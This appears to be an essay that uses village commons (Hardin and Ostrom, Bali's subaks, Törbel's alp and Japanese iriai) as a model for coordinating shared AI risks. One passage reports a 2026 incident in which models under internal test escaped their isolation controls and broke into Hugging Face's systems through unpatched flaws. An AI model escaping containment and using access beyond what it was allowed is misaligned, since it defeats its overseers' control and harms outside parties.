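# Village commons and ritual coordination as a model for governing shared AI risks

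## Shared AI risks, commons and self-government

A commons consists of a shared resource, the group that shares it and the rules for sharing it. Villages in many countries have managed pastures, forests and irrigation works this way for centuries, some of them using ceremonies to mark when people could plant, graze or cut. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a related problem. Rival companies and states that build powerful AI systems can each harm people far outside their own organisations or borders, and no world body can give orders to them all. Village commons are a reasonable place to look for ways that parties who endanger one another can keep a shared danger low without a common ruler. Some villages seem to have done something similar, although scholars disagree about how much kings and states had to do with it.

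A common-pool resource, such as fish in a bay, water in a river or grass on a mountainside, is hard to keep people out of, and whatever one user takes leaves less for others. Under open access, anyone may take from the resource, whereas a commons has members and rules. An externality is a harm or benefit that one party's action brings to others who did not choose it, as when a farmer upstream draws water and leaves less for the farmer below. A central authority is a single body that can set and enforce binding rules for all parties. Polycentric governance is government by many partly independent decision-making bodies that take account of one another. These can include courts and ministries, as long as no single body decides everything.

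### Hardin's argument and Ostrom's reply

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the American biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, which Hardin put at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, because all the herders share it. Every herder has the same incentive to add animals, so Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Suppose there are ten herders, and each extra cow earns its owner 1 unit but destroys 2 units' worth of grass, a loss of 0.2 for each herder. The owner gains 0.8 overall, while the other nine lose 1.8 between them, so the group is worse off by 1. If all ten add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 2. Even then, a herder who alone removed the extra cow would give up 1 unit to save 0.2.

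Hardin saw two ways out, private property and government regulation. His case for regulation is less authoritarian than its reputation suggests, since the only coercion he recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Still, his examples of agreed coercion are taxes, parking fines and laws against bank robbery, all of which a state enforces. *The Tragedy of the 'Tragedy of the Commons'* makes the broader complaint that writers cite Hardin for the phrase and then attach it to whatever solution they already favour.

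In *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom restated the argument as a game between two herders. If each grazes only half the animals the meadow can feed, each earns 10. If both graze as many as they like, each earns nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Overgrazing therefore earns a herder one unit more whatever the other does (11 against 10, or 0 against −1), so two sensible herders both overgraze and earn nothing. Ostrom objected to the policy that people drew from this prisoner's dilemma, not to its arithmetic. Unlike the jailed prisoners in the story, herders can often change their situation by talking, making rules and watching one another.

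Hardin's pasture "open to all" was an example of open access, which he mislabeled a commons. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, trace the error to two confusions, one between a scarce resource and the way people govern it, the other between open access and a commons. They add that Hardin assumed that herders could not communicate and cooperate. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) concluded from his critics' responses that his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged", and accepted that a managed commons may succeed or fail. This leaves a much narrower disagreement about who can manage a commons and under what conditions.

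One of Ostrom's examples is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting, sometimes violently, over the best spots. Over a decade of trial and error, the local cooperative worked out a rota. Each September the licensed fishers draw lots for named sites, and every day each boat moves one site east until January, then one site west until May. The fish migrate in the opposite direction to the boats in each season, and the rota gives every boat an equal chance at them. Cheating is hard because the fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early and will object. The fishers have settled the few breaches in the coffeehouse. The state also plays a part. The fishers deposit the list with the mayor and the local police, and national law gives such cooperatives jurisdiction over local arrangements.

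Why doesn't every group do this? Writing rules is itself work that benefits people who took no part in it, and so is policing them, which means that a group needs cooperation in order to create the means of cooperating. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, put the choice as a comparison. Let D be what a user expects to gain from new rules over the old ones. Against it stand C1, the effort of devising and agreeing the rules, C2, the short-term cost of changing one's habits, and C3, the lasting cost of monitoring and upkeep. New rules become feasible when

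D > C1 + C2 + C3

holds for every member of some coalition large enough to adopt them. Depending on the group's way of deciding, that coalition may be everyone, a majority or a ruling few, and it may impose losses on the rest. Self-government in this sense is compatible with a good deal of unfairness.

### The eight design principles

Ostrom at first hoped to find the particular rules that made some commons last. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalls weeks of reading cases and redoing statistics without success, because the rules varied too much from place to place. She then looked for more general features that the long-lived systems shared and the failed ones lacked. The result was a list of eight:

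1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows which resource the rules cover and who may use it.
2. **Benefits in proportion to costs.** What users receive matches what they put in, and the rules suit local conditions.
3. **Collective choice.** Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
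5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the offence.
6. **Conflict resolution.** Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. **Recognition of the right to organise.** Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nested enterprises.** In larger systems, small groups handle local matters and wider bodies handle what passes between them.

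The word "design" is a little misleading. Ostrom drew these principles from the cases afterwards, and did not think that the irrigators and herders had them in mind. Later studies have broadly supported them as regularities, but a group that copies them will not necessarily succeed.

The fifth principle puzzled Ostrom, who had spent fifteen years studying the police. According to the economics of crime, a penalty must outweigh the gain from the offence, allowing for the chance of getting caught, but in many commons the first fine is far too small for that. Her explanation is that the fine works mainly as information. It shows the offender that somebody noticed and that the others are still willing to trust them, and it shows everyone else that rule-breakers get caught. This only makes sense among people who are willing to cooperate as long as most others do. The seventh principle makes lasting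 self-government depend partly on the state choosing to allow it.

### What makes an AI hazard shared

A shared AI hazard is a danger from AI systems that one developer or state can cause and that others also suffer. There are at least four kinds.

The clearest shared AI risk is an accident at one developer that harms outsiders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The harm was an externality because Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

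Competitive pressure to skip testing is less visible. A firm that tests thoroughly bears the whole delay, while most of the safety benefit goes to others. After the July accident, OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and any rival that carried on as before could gain time on it. If frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models) expect each other to cut testing short, each has a reason to do so, just as the tenth herder has a reason to add a cow.

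Released models can also be misused. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them. A fraudster or hacker may use the model against people who have never dealt with its maker. Yet keeping models closed also has critics. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who held that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety and wanted every defender to have broad access to AI. However, releasing a model's weights so that every defender can use them also makes them available to attackers.

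The fourth kind is software flaws that AI finds faster than people fix them. The models in the July accident exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software for which no fix yet existed. According to Axios, OpenAI argued that the same skill could help security teams find flaws before attackers do and fix them at machine speed. That depends on fixes keeping up with discoveries. Until they do, everyone who runs the flawed software remains at risk, including people who have never used AI.

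The four hazards require agreement among different groups of people. A handful of frontier developers could, in principle, settle testing standards among themselves. Misuse and software flaws also involve the volunteers and firms who maintain old programs, as well as criminals, who will not join any association. Ostrom's first principle, knowing who is in the group, is therefore harder to meet here than in a village.

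### Using up a resource and causing a danger

Shared AI risks also differ from overgrazing because a cow eats grass that another cow could have eaten, while a model that breaks into a company's servers uses up nothing that the other developers wanted. Hardin noticed this kind of difference and treated pollution as the tragedy in reverse, in which people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. The incentive is much the same, since a polluter's share of the damage is smaller than the cost of cleaning the waste. But nobody can readily fence the air as owners can fence a pasture, so Hardin wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. Private ownership, one of his two solutions, is therefore mostly unavailable for a shared danger, and the case for a central authority looks stronger than it did for grass.

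Restraint also works differently. A neighbour's cow may eat the grass that one herder spares, but the safety that one developer provides protects everybody and is not used up, so developers are tempted to leave it to others. The pasture analogy can still be applied coherently by treating the total risk that a society will tolerate as the pasture, with each risky project using up a part. This requires a measure of how much has been used, however, and AI developers have no agreed one, while a herder can see a bare slope. A pasture also tends to wear out gradually, while a single AI accident could do most of its damage at once.

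Much of the writing that applies Ostrom's work to AI is about managing shared resources. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), for example, applies her eight principles to data, computing power and models that communities might hold in common. How to share these resources is a separate question from how to keep them from hurting people, and an answer that works well for one may work poorly for the other.

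### Three commons and the evidence they offer

The old cases mix the two problems in different proportions. In Bali, rice farmers who share irrigation works form an association called a subak. They hold rites and agree on planting schedules at water temples, each tied to a weir, a spring or a block of fields. The farmers use up one another's water, but they also endanger one another, because pests that breed in one field spread to the next.

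Villagers in the Swiss Alps have grazed cattle in common on high summer pastures, each called an alp, and have limited how many animals a household may send up. The main worry is overgrazing, so the alp most closely resembles Hardin's picture. Ostrom included one such village, Törbel, among her long-lasting cases.

Japanese villagers held iriai, a customary right to use nearby forest and grassland in common. Ostrom used three of their villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, as further examples. Overcutting left villagers with less fuel and fodder, and stripping a hillside could also cause erosion and flooding that harmed the people below.

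Ritual is most directly involved in the Bali case. A ritual here is a prescribed, repeated public act whose form and timing the participants do not choose afresh each time. No single type of evidence can settle whether the rites themselves help to keep order or only accompany arrangements that would work without them. Field and historical records can establish who made the rules, how long they lasted and what rulers contributed, but a village may thrive for reasons unrelated to its rules. Researchers can use game theory and agent-based models (computer simulations in which many simple decision-makers follow rules) to check whether a proposed mechanism would be enough to sustain cooperation, but they then have to defend their assumptions. Histories of breakdown are useful because a government or a market sometimes removes one part of an arrangement and leaves the rest in place. Comparing many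 communities helps researchers avoid studying only those that survived. Experiments let researchers change one condition at a time, but usually for small stakes and over a few hours. The only direct evidence about AI is what developers and governments have done together so far, and that record covers a few years, compared with centuries for the villages.

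## Field and historical records of Bali's irrigation associations

Balinese rice grows in flooded terraces, but the rivers that supply them run in deep gorges. Farmers therefore build weirs, low barriers that divert part of a river into a tunnel. The tunnel may run for a kilometre or more before it comes out on lower ground. Canals then carry the water to the top of a terraced hillside, and it flows down through the terraces. SES Library's *Balinese Subak Irrigation System*, a case file drawn from older fieldwork, describes weirs of earth, logs and stones that a flash flood could easily wash away.

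### Water shortage and pests

Whoever farms nearest the weir can take the water first. The river often cannot supply every field at once, and demand is highest at the start of a crop, when farmers have to soak the dry soil. If all the neighbours plant in the same week, those farthest downstream may run short. They could plant at different times, since Bali is warm enough for rice all year, but then rats, insects and plant diseases can move from field to field and always have a growing crop. Farmers can starve the pests only by leaving a wide area without rice at the same time, so a farmer who clears a single field achieves very little.

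In *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (2004), the anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing and the social scientist John Miller put pest losses at around 1% with synchronised harvests and more than 50% with continual cropping. Neighbours who plant a few weeks apart would presumably lose something in between. Scholars dispute how far planting dates explain the pest outbreaks that followed the government's rice programme of the 1970s.

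Water shortages harm only downstream farmers, but pests spread in both directions. Upstream farmers therefore benefit from leaving enough water for their downstream neighbours to plant at the same time, because simultaneous planting limits pests.

Balinese farmers have names for two ways of timing their planting. Under *tulak sumur* ("reject the wellspring"), everyone plants when they like, which favours farmers upstream. Under *kerta masa* ("lawful" or "good timing"), farmers agree on a schedule. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) reports that farmers across the island recognise both systems and see tulak sumur as rare and problematic.

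Subaks in the same valley can agree on a schedule with different planting dates. In the SES Library case, higher subaks planted earlier than lower ones so that their heaviest demands for water did not coincide. The farmers have to choose an area to plant together that is large enough to starve the pests but small enough for the available water to irrigate. The best size changes from year to year with the rain and the pests.

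### From the single subak to the lake temple

A subak covers the land irrigated by a shared water source, usually one weir and its main canal. Its members therefore often come from several villages, and a farmer with scattered plots may belong to more than one subak. Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside (2017), in *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, report that subaks range from 4 hectares to over 800 and have 50 to 400 farmers.

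The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz described a subak, or irrigation association, near the village of Thingan that had 455 members in four sections in 1957–59. According to SES Library, each member had one vote in electing the head, however much land they farmed. Fees depended on how much of the subak's land a member held. Part of the money paid 160 of the members to maintain the canals and watch the water, and those who broke the rules paid fines.

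The arrangement of Bali's water temples follows that of the canals. Lansing and Miller illustrate this with two weirs on the upper Petanu river in southern Bali. The Bayad weir waters 100 hectares, which belong to a single subak. It has a shrine at the weir (*Pura Ulun Empelan*) and a "Head of the Rice Fields" temple (*Pura Ulun Swi*) above the terraces. A few kilometres downstream, the Manuaba weir waters 350 hectares and ten subaks. It also has a weir shrine, but its terraces form two large blocks, each with its own Ulun Swi temple. Both congregations also belong to a larger *Masceti* temple, which represents the whole Manuaba system. The extra level exists where more groups have to share water, although the temple layout varies between valleys for historical as well as ecological reasons.

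Once a year, farmers representing the ten Manuaba subaks meet at the Masceti temple to decide on a cropping pattern. The farmers in each subak choose their irrigation schedule by consensus at their own meetings. Priests perform the rites but do not make these decisions.

This division is less clear at the top of the temple network. The highest temple, Pura Ulun Danu Batur, stands on the rim of a volcano above a crater lake, which the Balinese regard as the source of much of their irrigation water. Brooks and colleagues describe priests there who arbitrate disputes and approve new canals and tunnels. Subak members also make offerings at Batur every year and receive guidance on when to start planting, while the lower temples decide the details. SES Library goes further and calls the high priest the head of all 45 subaks in the region.

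Ritual also directly determines some of the planting schedule. Stephan Lorenzen, an anthropologist who worked in the rice fields and belonged to a subak, studied six subaks that shared a dam in Badung district. Lorenzen (2006) explains in *I am just borrowing water, but I will return it* that many ceremonies mark particular stages in the rice's growth. Two of the subaks lay in the same customary village and held their ceremonies jointly, so they had to start planting soon after each other. They also had a financial reason to do so, because the larger ceremonies are very expensive and sharing them saves money.

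In *Land Donations and the Gift of Water*, the anthropologist Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin (2011) reports that priests at a sanctuary near Batur set the date of the new year for the wider region by watching for the Pleiades to reappear in July or August. This date determined the farming year, the timing of the water's movement from the source through the valleys to the sea, and when villages were to come to the temple festivals. Printed calendars have since made the yearly calculation unnecessary.

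In *Priests and Programmers*, the book that made the water temples famous, Lansing argued that the rites are a basic ingredient of rice production, not just a reflection of practical needs. The field records support at least a modest version of this claim, since the rites supply dates, meeting places and a reason to attend. But people can have several reasons for keeping the rites going. *Water Rights and Legal Pluralism*, a study of irrigation in the village of Blahpane, describes both farmers and the government maintaining subak rituals strategically.

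### Written rules and borrowed water

Under their formal rules, subaks fine members for stealing water or missing meetings and work days, and in serious cases they can cut off a farmer's water or expel the farmer. A regional network can shut off the water to an entire subak. According to Brooks and colleagues, upstream farmers admitted to Lansing that they were often tempted to take a little extra, but he found such cheating rare and mostly confined to the smallest canals.

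Cheating is fairly easy to see in the traditional canals because farmers can check the openings that divide the water. At each fork, a wooden or concrete divider has openings whose widths farmers measure in *tek-tek*, a unit about 8 centimetres wide and 2 deep. Each branch gets a fixed share of whatever water arrives, so in a drought everyone's flow shrinks in the same proportion without anybody having to measure it.

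In practice, people in the six subaks that Lorenzen studied hardly ever enforced the formal penalties. Farmers and subak heads "borrowed" water from one another, sometimes at night and without asking, and the others generally accepted it. In one case, a storm blocked a tunnel and left 15 hectares of newly transplanted rice short of water. The head of that subak visited the head of a larger one and asked to close one of its two gates for 24 hours. The larger subak was ploughing and needed all the water it could get, so the two heads settled on seven hours a night for two nights, ending just before the tractors started work. The lender later told Lorenzen that the borrower had moved the gates without permission before. Nobody had fined the borrower, but the lender said he would get only minimal cooperation because of it.

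The state had replaced these six subaks' old dividers with adjustable gates in the 1980s and grouped the subaks into a federation in 2001. A district official called the *sedahan yeh*, who collects land taxes and deals with subak matters, then tried to formalise the borrowing. A subak head who wanted water would apply to the sedahan, who would consult the other heads and send a letter to the gatekeeper. The heads approved this procedure but hardly ever used it. It was slow, and they thought it impolite because bringing in an official implied a serious personal quarrel.

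In 2005, the federation agreed that its subaks would start planting at 21-day intervals. In one subak, some farmers abandoned the common planting schedule, and several asked the head to resign. Lorenzen concluded that the informal arrangements had been the system's strength. We can't generalize from one reform to all of Bali, but in this case neighbouring groups had an official mediator available and preferred to bargain without one.

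### What the surveys and measurements found

If pests are why upstream farmers share water, those farmers should worry more about pests, and farmers further downstream should worry more about water. A 1998 survey tested this in ten subaks by asking 150 farmers whether pest damage or water shortages were worse. The researchers chose five farmers at random from each of the upstream, middle and downstream parts of every subak.

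The published accounts describe the upstream answers differently. Lansing and Miller report that upstream farmers were about evenly split, while those in the middle and downstream were almost exclusively concerned about water. In the later paper, Lansing and colleagues write that upstream farmers "worry more about pests" and give a statistical test (χ² = 14.083, P < 0.001). Both descriptions can be true if "more" means more than the farmers below them. The test shows that answers varied with a farmer's position on the canal, not that most upstream farmers feared pests above all. An even split upstream could produce that result if nearly everyone below named water. Upstream farmers have the best access to water, yet about half of them seem to have thought shortages were the bigger problem, which is odd if they never run short.

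The contrast was clearer between subaks. Six of the ten formed three pairs, in which the downstream subak got most of its water from the upstream one. Among these 90 farmers, upstream farmers were more concerned about pests and downstream farmers about water. This comparison involves only three pairs, but it is more useful than the one within subaks, because farmers in the same subak already have family ties and long acquaintance to keep them cooperating.

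A worry doesn't necessarily motivate a decision, but the researchers had some better evidence of motive from videotapes of monthly meetings between the heads of the ten subaks and four others. Upstream heads were more willing to synchronise planting when they saw a threat from pests. Planting was more synchronised in years of high pest damage and more fragmented in years of light rain.

The researchers also looked at harvests, since unequal ones would suggest that upstream farmers were exploiting their position. In a survey of 40 farmers in the Petanu valley, 39 said their harvest was about the same as that of others in their subak, and measured yields on test plots were typically within 5% of one another. Farmers' answers about other subaks varied much more, which Lansing and Miller plausibly attribute to farmers knowing less about what happens elsewhere. The farmers' testimony is therefore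 good evidence of fairness within a subak but weak evidence of fairness between subaks, which the higher-level temples are supposed to coordinate.

Measurements of the water itself give stronger evidence that farmers kept to their agreements. In a group of ten subaks that practised kerta masa, Lansing and colleagues found that irrigation flows correlated perfectly with the agreed schedules. Because all ten had an agreement in place, the measurements don't show how often subaks fail to reach one or let it lapse. Some certainly do. Lansing recorded one subak that collapsed completely because of poor leadership and disorganisation, and *Questionnaire data analysis using information geometry*, which uses a later survey of 20 subaks, notes that they do not all function equally well.

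All these observations date from long after the Dutch abolished Bali's kingdoms in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. They show farmers coordinating without a king, but not whether their ancestors did.

### Kings, lords and irrigation taxes

Scholars have long debated whether large irrigation systems need a state. Hauser-Schäublin (2003), in *The precolonial balinese state reconsidered*, traces the question to Karl Marx, who thought organising irrigation was a central task of rulers in what he called "Oriental" societies. Bali became a prominent counterexample. According to *The Balinese Subak*, Geertz stressed the almost complete autonomy of Balinese villages and subaks, and Lansing added the temples to explain how so many small groups could coordinate. Lansing and Miller describe a system that had worked for centuries "without centralized control".

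Two specialists on Bali have objected to this. One is the historian Henk Schulte Nordholt, who used archives and long fieldwork in Mengwi, a former kingdom in the south of the island. In *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management* (2010), he argues that large-scale irrigation there depended largely on the ruling dynasty's involvement before the Dutch took over. His claim is about large works, so farmers could still have run the small canals themselves.

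Hauser-Schäublin makes a broader case, mainly about the 19th century. Kings sometimes created new subaks to bring more land under rice, and an 18th-century Balinese ruler of neighbouring Lombok directed peasants to form them for the same purpose. Rulers could also override a subak's control of its water. When a canal crossed several territories, an upstream ruler at war could divert the water to wither the enemy's crops, or dam it and then break the dam to cause a flood.

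In drier areas such as north Bali, upstream farmers often used up the water before it reached the subaks below. Those subaks sometimes asked the king, or an official he appointed called the *sedahan agung*, to step in. The king would issue a written regulation stating which subak could use the water, when and for what purpose. The king was then setting the irrigation schedule, which in Lansing's account farmers set themselves.

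Rulers and temples also drew income from rice farming. Villagers and subak members owed unpaid labour on royal land, and tenants of the nobility owed their landlords a share of the crop or a tax. Farmers who built a new dam owed a tax, sometimes called *suwinih*, payable in money at the Batur temple's main festival. The temple also asked subak heads for payments, sometimes based on how many weirs or dams their subak had. Part of this money paid for building and maintaining irrigation works.

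The Batur temple was a major landowner. Two of its palm-leaf manuscripts name 76 supporting villages, many of which farmed temple-owned rice land. Kings seem to have initiated most of the land gifts whose history is known. In the early 1880s, for example, the king of Bangli gave a village leader a noble title and asked him to donate rice fields to Batur in exchange.

Hauser-Schäublin's estimate that the temple took about half the harvest from its fields is doubtful. She assumes that a *tenah*, the local unit of land, produced a single 25-kilogram sheaf, but she also cites an estimate that a tenah covered between 2,700 and 7,500 square metres. A field of that size would normally produce far more rice, which would make the temple's share much smaller than half.

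The temple had its own penalty. Peasants feared that if they failed in their obligations for three years running, the gods would curse them, the priests would refuse them holy water, and their crops would then fail. Lansing and Miller argue that the water temples need no formal power of enforcement, because farmers gain from following the schedule anyway. That may be true of the schedule, but being able to withhold holy water gave the temple a good deal of power over believers when it came to payments.

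Neither side trusts the other's sources. In their 2012 reply to critics, Lansing and Thérèse de Vet dismissed Hauser-Schäublin's conclusions as a literal reading of myths in palm-leaf manuscripts. They played down Schulte Nordholt's evidence as four written sources, a poem and some interviews, and quoted colonial reports and a passage of Balinese verse to argue that lords did not manage irrigation. In *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, Hauser-Schäublin (2012) objected that they treated poetry as history while refusing to accept chronicles, and that Schulte Nordholt's article rested on a book of archival research. She also accused them of choosing old European reports without asking how reliable they were, such as that of Thomas Stamford Raffles, who called the soil the private property of the subject but despised the region's "feudal" kings.

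Both have a point. Palm-leaf texts decay and need recopying, which Hauser-Schäublin acknowledges made them easy to change when politics changed. Someone also seems to have erased some dates and rulers' names. The temple's lists record its requests rather than the villages' deliveries, although a delivery list, possibly from the early 20th century, matches them closely. European visitors' reports have the opposite weakness, since a traveller could easily miss a lord's role in a dam that was already standing.

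They also disagree about continuity. Both sides accept that the word *subak* appears in 11th-century inscriptions. Hauser-Schäublin denies that it has always meant the same thing, or that the organisation stayed unchanged for 900 years, as she takes Lansing to suggest. The vocabulary did change. *Rotting Banyu dan Suwinih Sebagai Penerapan Pajak*, a study of old Balinese taxes by Kamandalu, Laksmi and colleagues, describes two later terms, *sedahan* for a larger subak territory and *tempek* for a subdivision. The age of the word *subak* is therefore poor evidence that today's elections and annual meetings are equally old.

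### Which tasks needed a ruler

The claim that Bali's irrigation needed no centre is too strong for its history as a whole. Kings founded some subaks, dynasties helped with large works, and rulers settled disputes that the subaks could not settle themselves. The claim is better supported for the routine task of agreeing on planting dates among neighbouring subaks, where the modern evidence is direct and most of the critics' examples don't apply. Hauser-Schäublin herself describes the subak as a pragmatic working partnership that kept rich landowners from taking more than their share of the water.

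Brooks and colleagues similarly find the evidence for a bottom-up origin of the subaks more compelling, and think it unlikely that kings designed such an intricate system from scratch. But they see no need to choose between the two accounts. Kings competed for followers and tax revenue, so they had reason to want good harvests and could have spread practices that farmers had worked out. The balance of power probably also shifted. When a dynasty weakened, villages took back control of their land, and a new ruler might turn the villagers into tenants again.

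The subaks outlived Bali's kings, which suggests that they did not need a royal court for their daily work. However, colonial and then Indonesian governments replaced the kings, a provincial regulation of 1972 formally recognises the subaks, and the sedahan still collects taxes and mediates between them. The subaks are therefore an example of polycentric governance that operates within a state.

The two accounts may fit together. Subaks turned to the king where upstream farmers had left too little water for those below, and the modern meetings fragmented in years of light rain. In both situations, water was so scarce that keeping it mattered more to upstream farmers than joint pest control. If this explanation is right, Balinese farmers could manage without a ruler as long as upstream farmers worried enough about pests spreading from their neighbours' fields to share water, and they needed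 one most when water shortages outweighed that worry.

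## Field and historical records of Swiss pastures and Japanese village forests

Bali's upstream farmers had an incentive to share water because pests could spread to them from the fields below. Without a similar incentive, Swiss herders and Japanese grass-cutters depended more on written limits, inspections and fines. Their situation was closer to Hardin's pasture, where each user gains by taking a little more.

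### Törbel's written rules

Törbel has about 600 inhabitants and lies on a steep slope in Valais, a canton (state) in southern Switzerland. Its families own their hay meadows, grain plots, gardens and vineyards, while the village holds the alp, forest, paths and stony waste land in common. The American anthropologist Robert Netting began research there in 1970 and used the village archive to trace who had held which land. He published the main results in *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (Netting, 1976).

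On 1 February 1483, 22 named residents of Törbel met in nearby Visp and formed an association to regulate the alp, the waste land and the forest. They barred any outsider (*Fremde*) who bought or occupied land in Törbel from grazing the commons or felling timber. Owning land did not by itself give someone a share in the commons, and the existing holders of land and water rights kept the power to decide whom to admit. Netting thinks the residents were mostly writing down older customs, and that they closed the commons because the population was putting pressure on the land.

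More rules followed over the next fifty years. The village drew up an inventory of its common lands in 1507. In 1517, it limited each citizen's herd on the alp to the number of cows he could keep through the winter. Two years later, it fixed the boundaries of the common land and the widths of the horse roads, cow paths and logging tracks. In 1531, the citizens of Törbel and neighbouring Burgen adopted a code of 24 statutes. These covered matters such as immigration, hunting on the alp, damage by livestock to private plots, the spread of cattle disease and the settlement of disputes. Sixty men subscribed to it on behalf of their own families and nine others.

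The documents are good evidence for about five centuries of common management. In the abstract of a later paper, *Unequal Commoners and Uncommon Equity*, Netting (1993) speculated that Celtic settlers ran their pastures in much the same way in the late Bronze Age, but no written record goes back nearly that far.

### How the winter rule works

Suppose a household's meadows yield enough hay to keep three cows until spring. It may then send three cows to the alp. If it buys two more in May to fatten on the common grass and sell in autumn, it will arrive with five, and the neighbours know that only three stood in its barn in February. They can tell it has brought too many without measuring the grass or working out how much damage two more cows would do.

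Counting the cows also takes little extra work. A few herdsmen look after the whole village's cows during the summer and make cheese from the milk. Each family's share of the cheese depends on how many cows it sent, so, as Ostrom points out, somebody has to count them at the start of the season anyway. An owner has little reason to hide a cow, because he would get no cheese for it. A local official called the *Gewalthaber* fined households that exceeded their limit and kept half of each fine. These fines were substantial, unlike the small first penalties that Ostrom found in many other commons.

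A household that wanted to send a fourth cow would need more meadow. If it bought the meadow from a neighbour, the neighbour could winter one fewer cow and the village total would stay the same. Hardin's herder could add a cow without owning any land to feed it, but a household in Törbel needed enough hay to feed the extra cow through the winter. The rule therefore used private land to limit the use of common land. It also carried private inequality into the commons, since a family with twice as much hay could send twice as many cows.

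The rule limits the herd to what the village's hay can feed, which may be more than the alp can feed. If the meadows could feed 120 cows through the winter but the alp had grass for only 100, every household could obey the rule and the village would still overgraze. Better irrigation or more manure on the meadows would then make the problem worse. Villagers could still notice trouble, because poor grass soon reduced the milk, and owners walked up on Sundays to look at their cows and discussed the state of the pasture.

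Haller, Bertogliati and colleagues found winter limits of this kind in the five Swiss regions they compared in *Transformation and diversity*. Ostrom's list of the limits other villages used, drawn from a review of the German-language literature, includes limits based on the area of a farmer's meadows, the value of the farmer's land in the valley and the number of shares held in a cooperative. A few villages let every citizen send the same number of animals. On the Brischern alp, also in Valais, members could sell or bequeath their grazing rights in units as small as one "hoof", an eighth of a cow, according to *Common Property and Natural Resources in the Alps*, an article from the forest policy chair at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich.

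Ostrom reports that overuse of alpine meadows is rare in this literature. In some of the exceptions, several villages shared one alp without a common set of rules.

### Why pasture stayed common and meadows became private

Törbel's villagers kept the alp and the forest in common although they knew private property well. Netting found a notarised contract from 1392 for the sale of three grain fields, and similar sales appear regularly after that.

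Netting argues that how people use land largely determines how they own it, unless an outside power dictates otherwise. Common ownership suits land that yields little per hectare, especially if the yield is infrequent or unreliable and people can do little to improve it. It also suits land that people have to use over a large area, with more labour or money than one household can supply.

The alp has all these features. It lies above 2,000 metres, has thin soil, and is free of snow only in summer. The grass is too sparse to mow for hay, and the best grazing may shift from place to place, so a herd needs a wide area with access to water and shelter. A family with its own small strip might find no grass there when it needed some. It would also have to pay for fences and spare someone to watch the cows just when everyone was needed for haymaking. By pooling their cows, the villagers could leave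 the summer's milking and cheesemaking to a handful of men.

A good meadow, by contrast, reliably gives two crops of hay a year plus several weeks of grazing. One family can work it, and its owner can increase the yield with water and manure. Gardens are even easier to divide, and many in Törbel cover less than 70 square metres.

Netting puts more weight on restraint when discussing the forest. Much of the timber is slow-growing larch, and villagers can do little to make it grow faster, so they must cut no more than grows back. The elected council decides how much to fell each year. Officials mark the trees and divide them into equal shares. Teams of three households receive the shares by lot and fell the trees together. Common ownership also helps because a family's need for wood changes from one generation to the next, while a private plot would stay the same size.

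Land transfers in the archive fit this theory. The village bought or traded for private parcels in or beside the alp at least seven times between 1400 and 1833. These were high, dry meadows that had given their owners poor and irregular hay. The fit is weaker evidence because Netting derived his five features from the same village they are meant to explain. However, Ostrom judged that the common lands of three Japanese villages, which had no connection with the Alps, met the same conditions.

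The theory is less helpful for explaining differences between regions. Head-König (2015), in *Common land and collective property in pre-Alpine and Alpine Switzerland*, notes that collective ownership is most common in the centre and east of upland Switzerland, and connects this with different political ideas. How much land a group held also depended on when it formed and how successful it was at acquiring land. Altitude and soil can explain why a village would want to own its pasture in common, but not whether a lord or a rich family would allow it, or who would count as a villager.

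### Iriai on the slopes of Mount Fuji

Japanese farmers needed the uncultivated hills at least as much as Swiss farmers needed the alp. They went there for thatch, firewood, charcoal and animal fodder, and for leaves and grass to fertilise their fields. Estimates of when they began to regulate this use vary. The economist Gaku Mitsumata puts it around the 12th century (The Japan Times, *Fuji meet wrestles with issues common to commons worldwide*, 2013). *The Medieval Origins of Common Land in Japan* dates it to the 14th century in central Japan, when villagers agreed to limit their use as population growth reduced the uncultivated land. By the end of the Tokugawa period (1600–1867), when shoguns (military rulers) governed Japan, about half of the country's forest and mountain grassland was under iriai.

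The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three villages north of Mount Fuji: Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka (which Ostrom spells Yamanoka). Hirano was old, rich and hierarchical. Nagaike was a small offshoot of it, with 38 households of similar wealth, and Yamanaka was the largest and poorest. In her chapter of *Making the Commons Work*, McKean draws on Japanese historical research and on interviews with elderly villagers, whose memories went back to the 1920s. The most vivid details therefore come from the last decades of the system, long after the shogunate ended.

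Rights belonged to households. A large family got the same share as a small one, so nobody could claim more by having more children. Splitting one household into two would have brought a second share, but it needed permission from the village authorities, who were usually reluctant to give it. Households belonged to groups called *kumi*, which shared out much of the work and the harvest.

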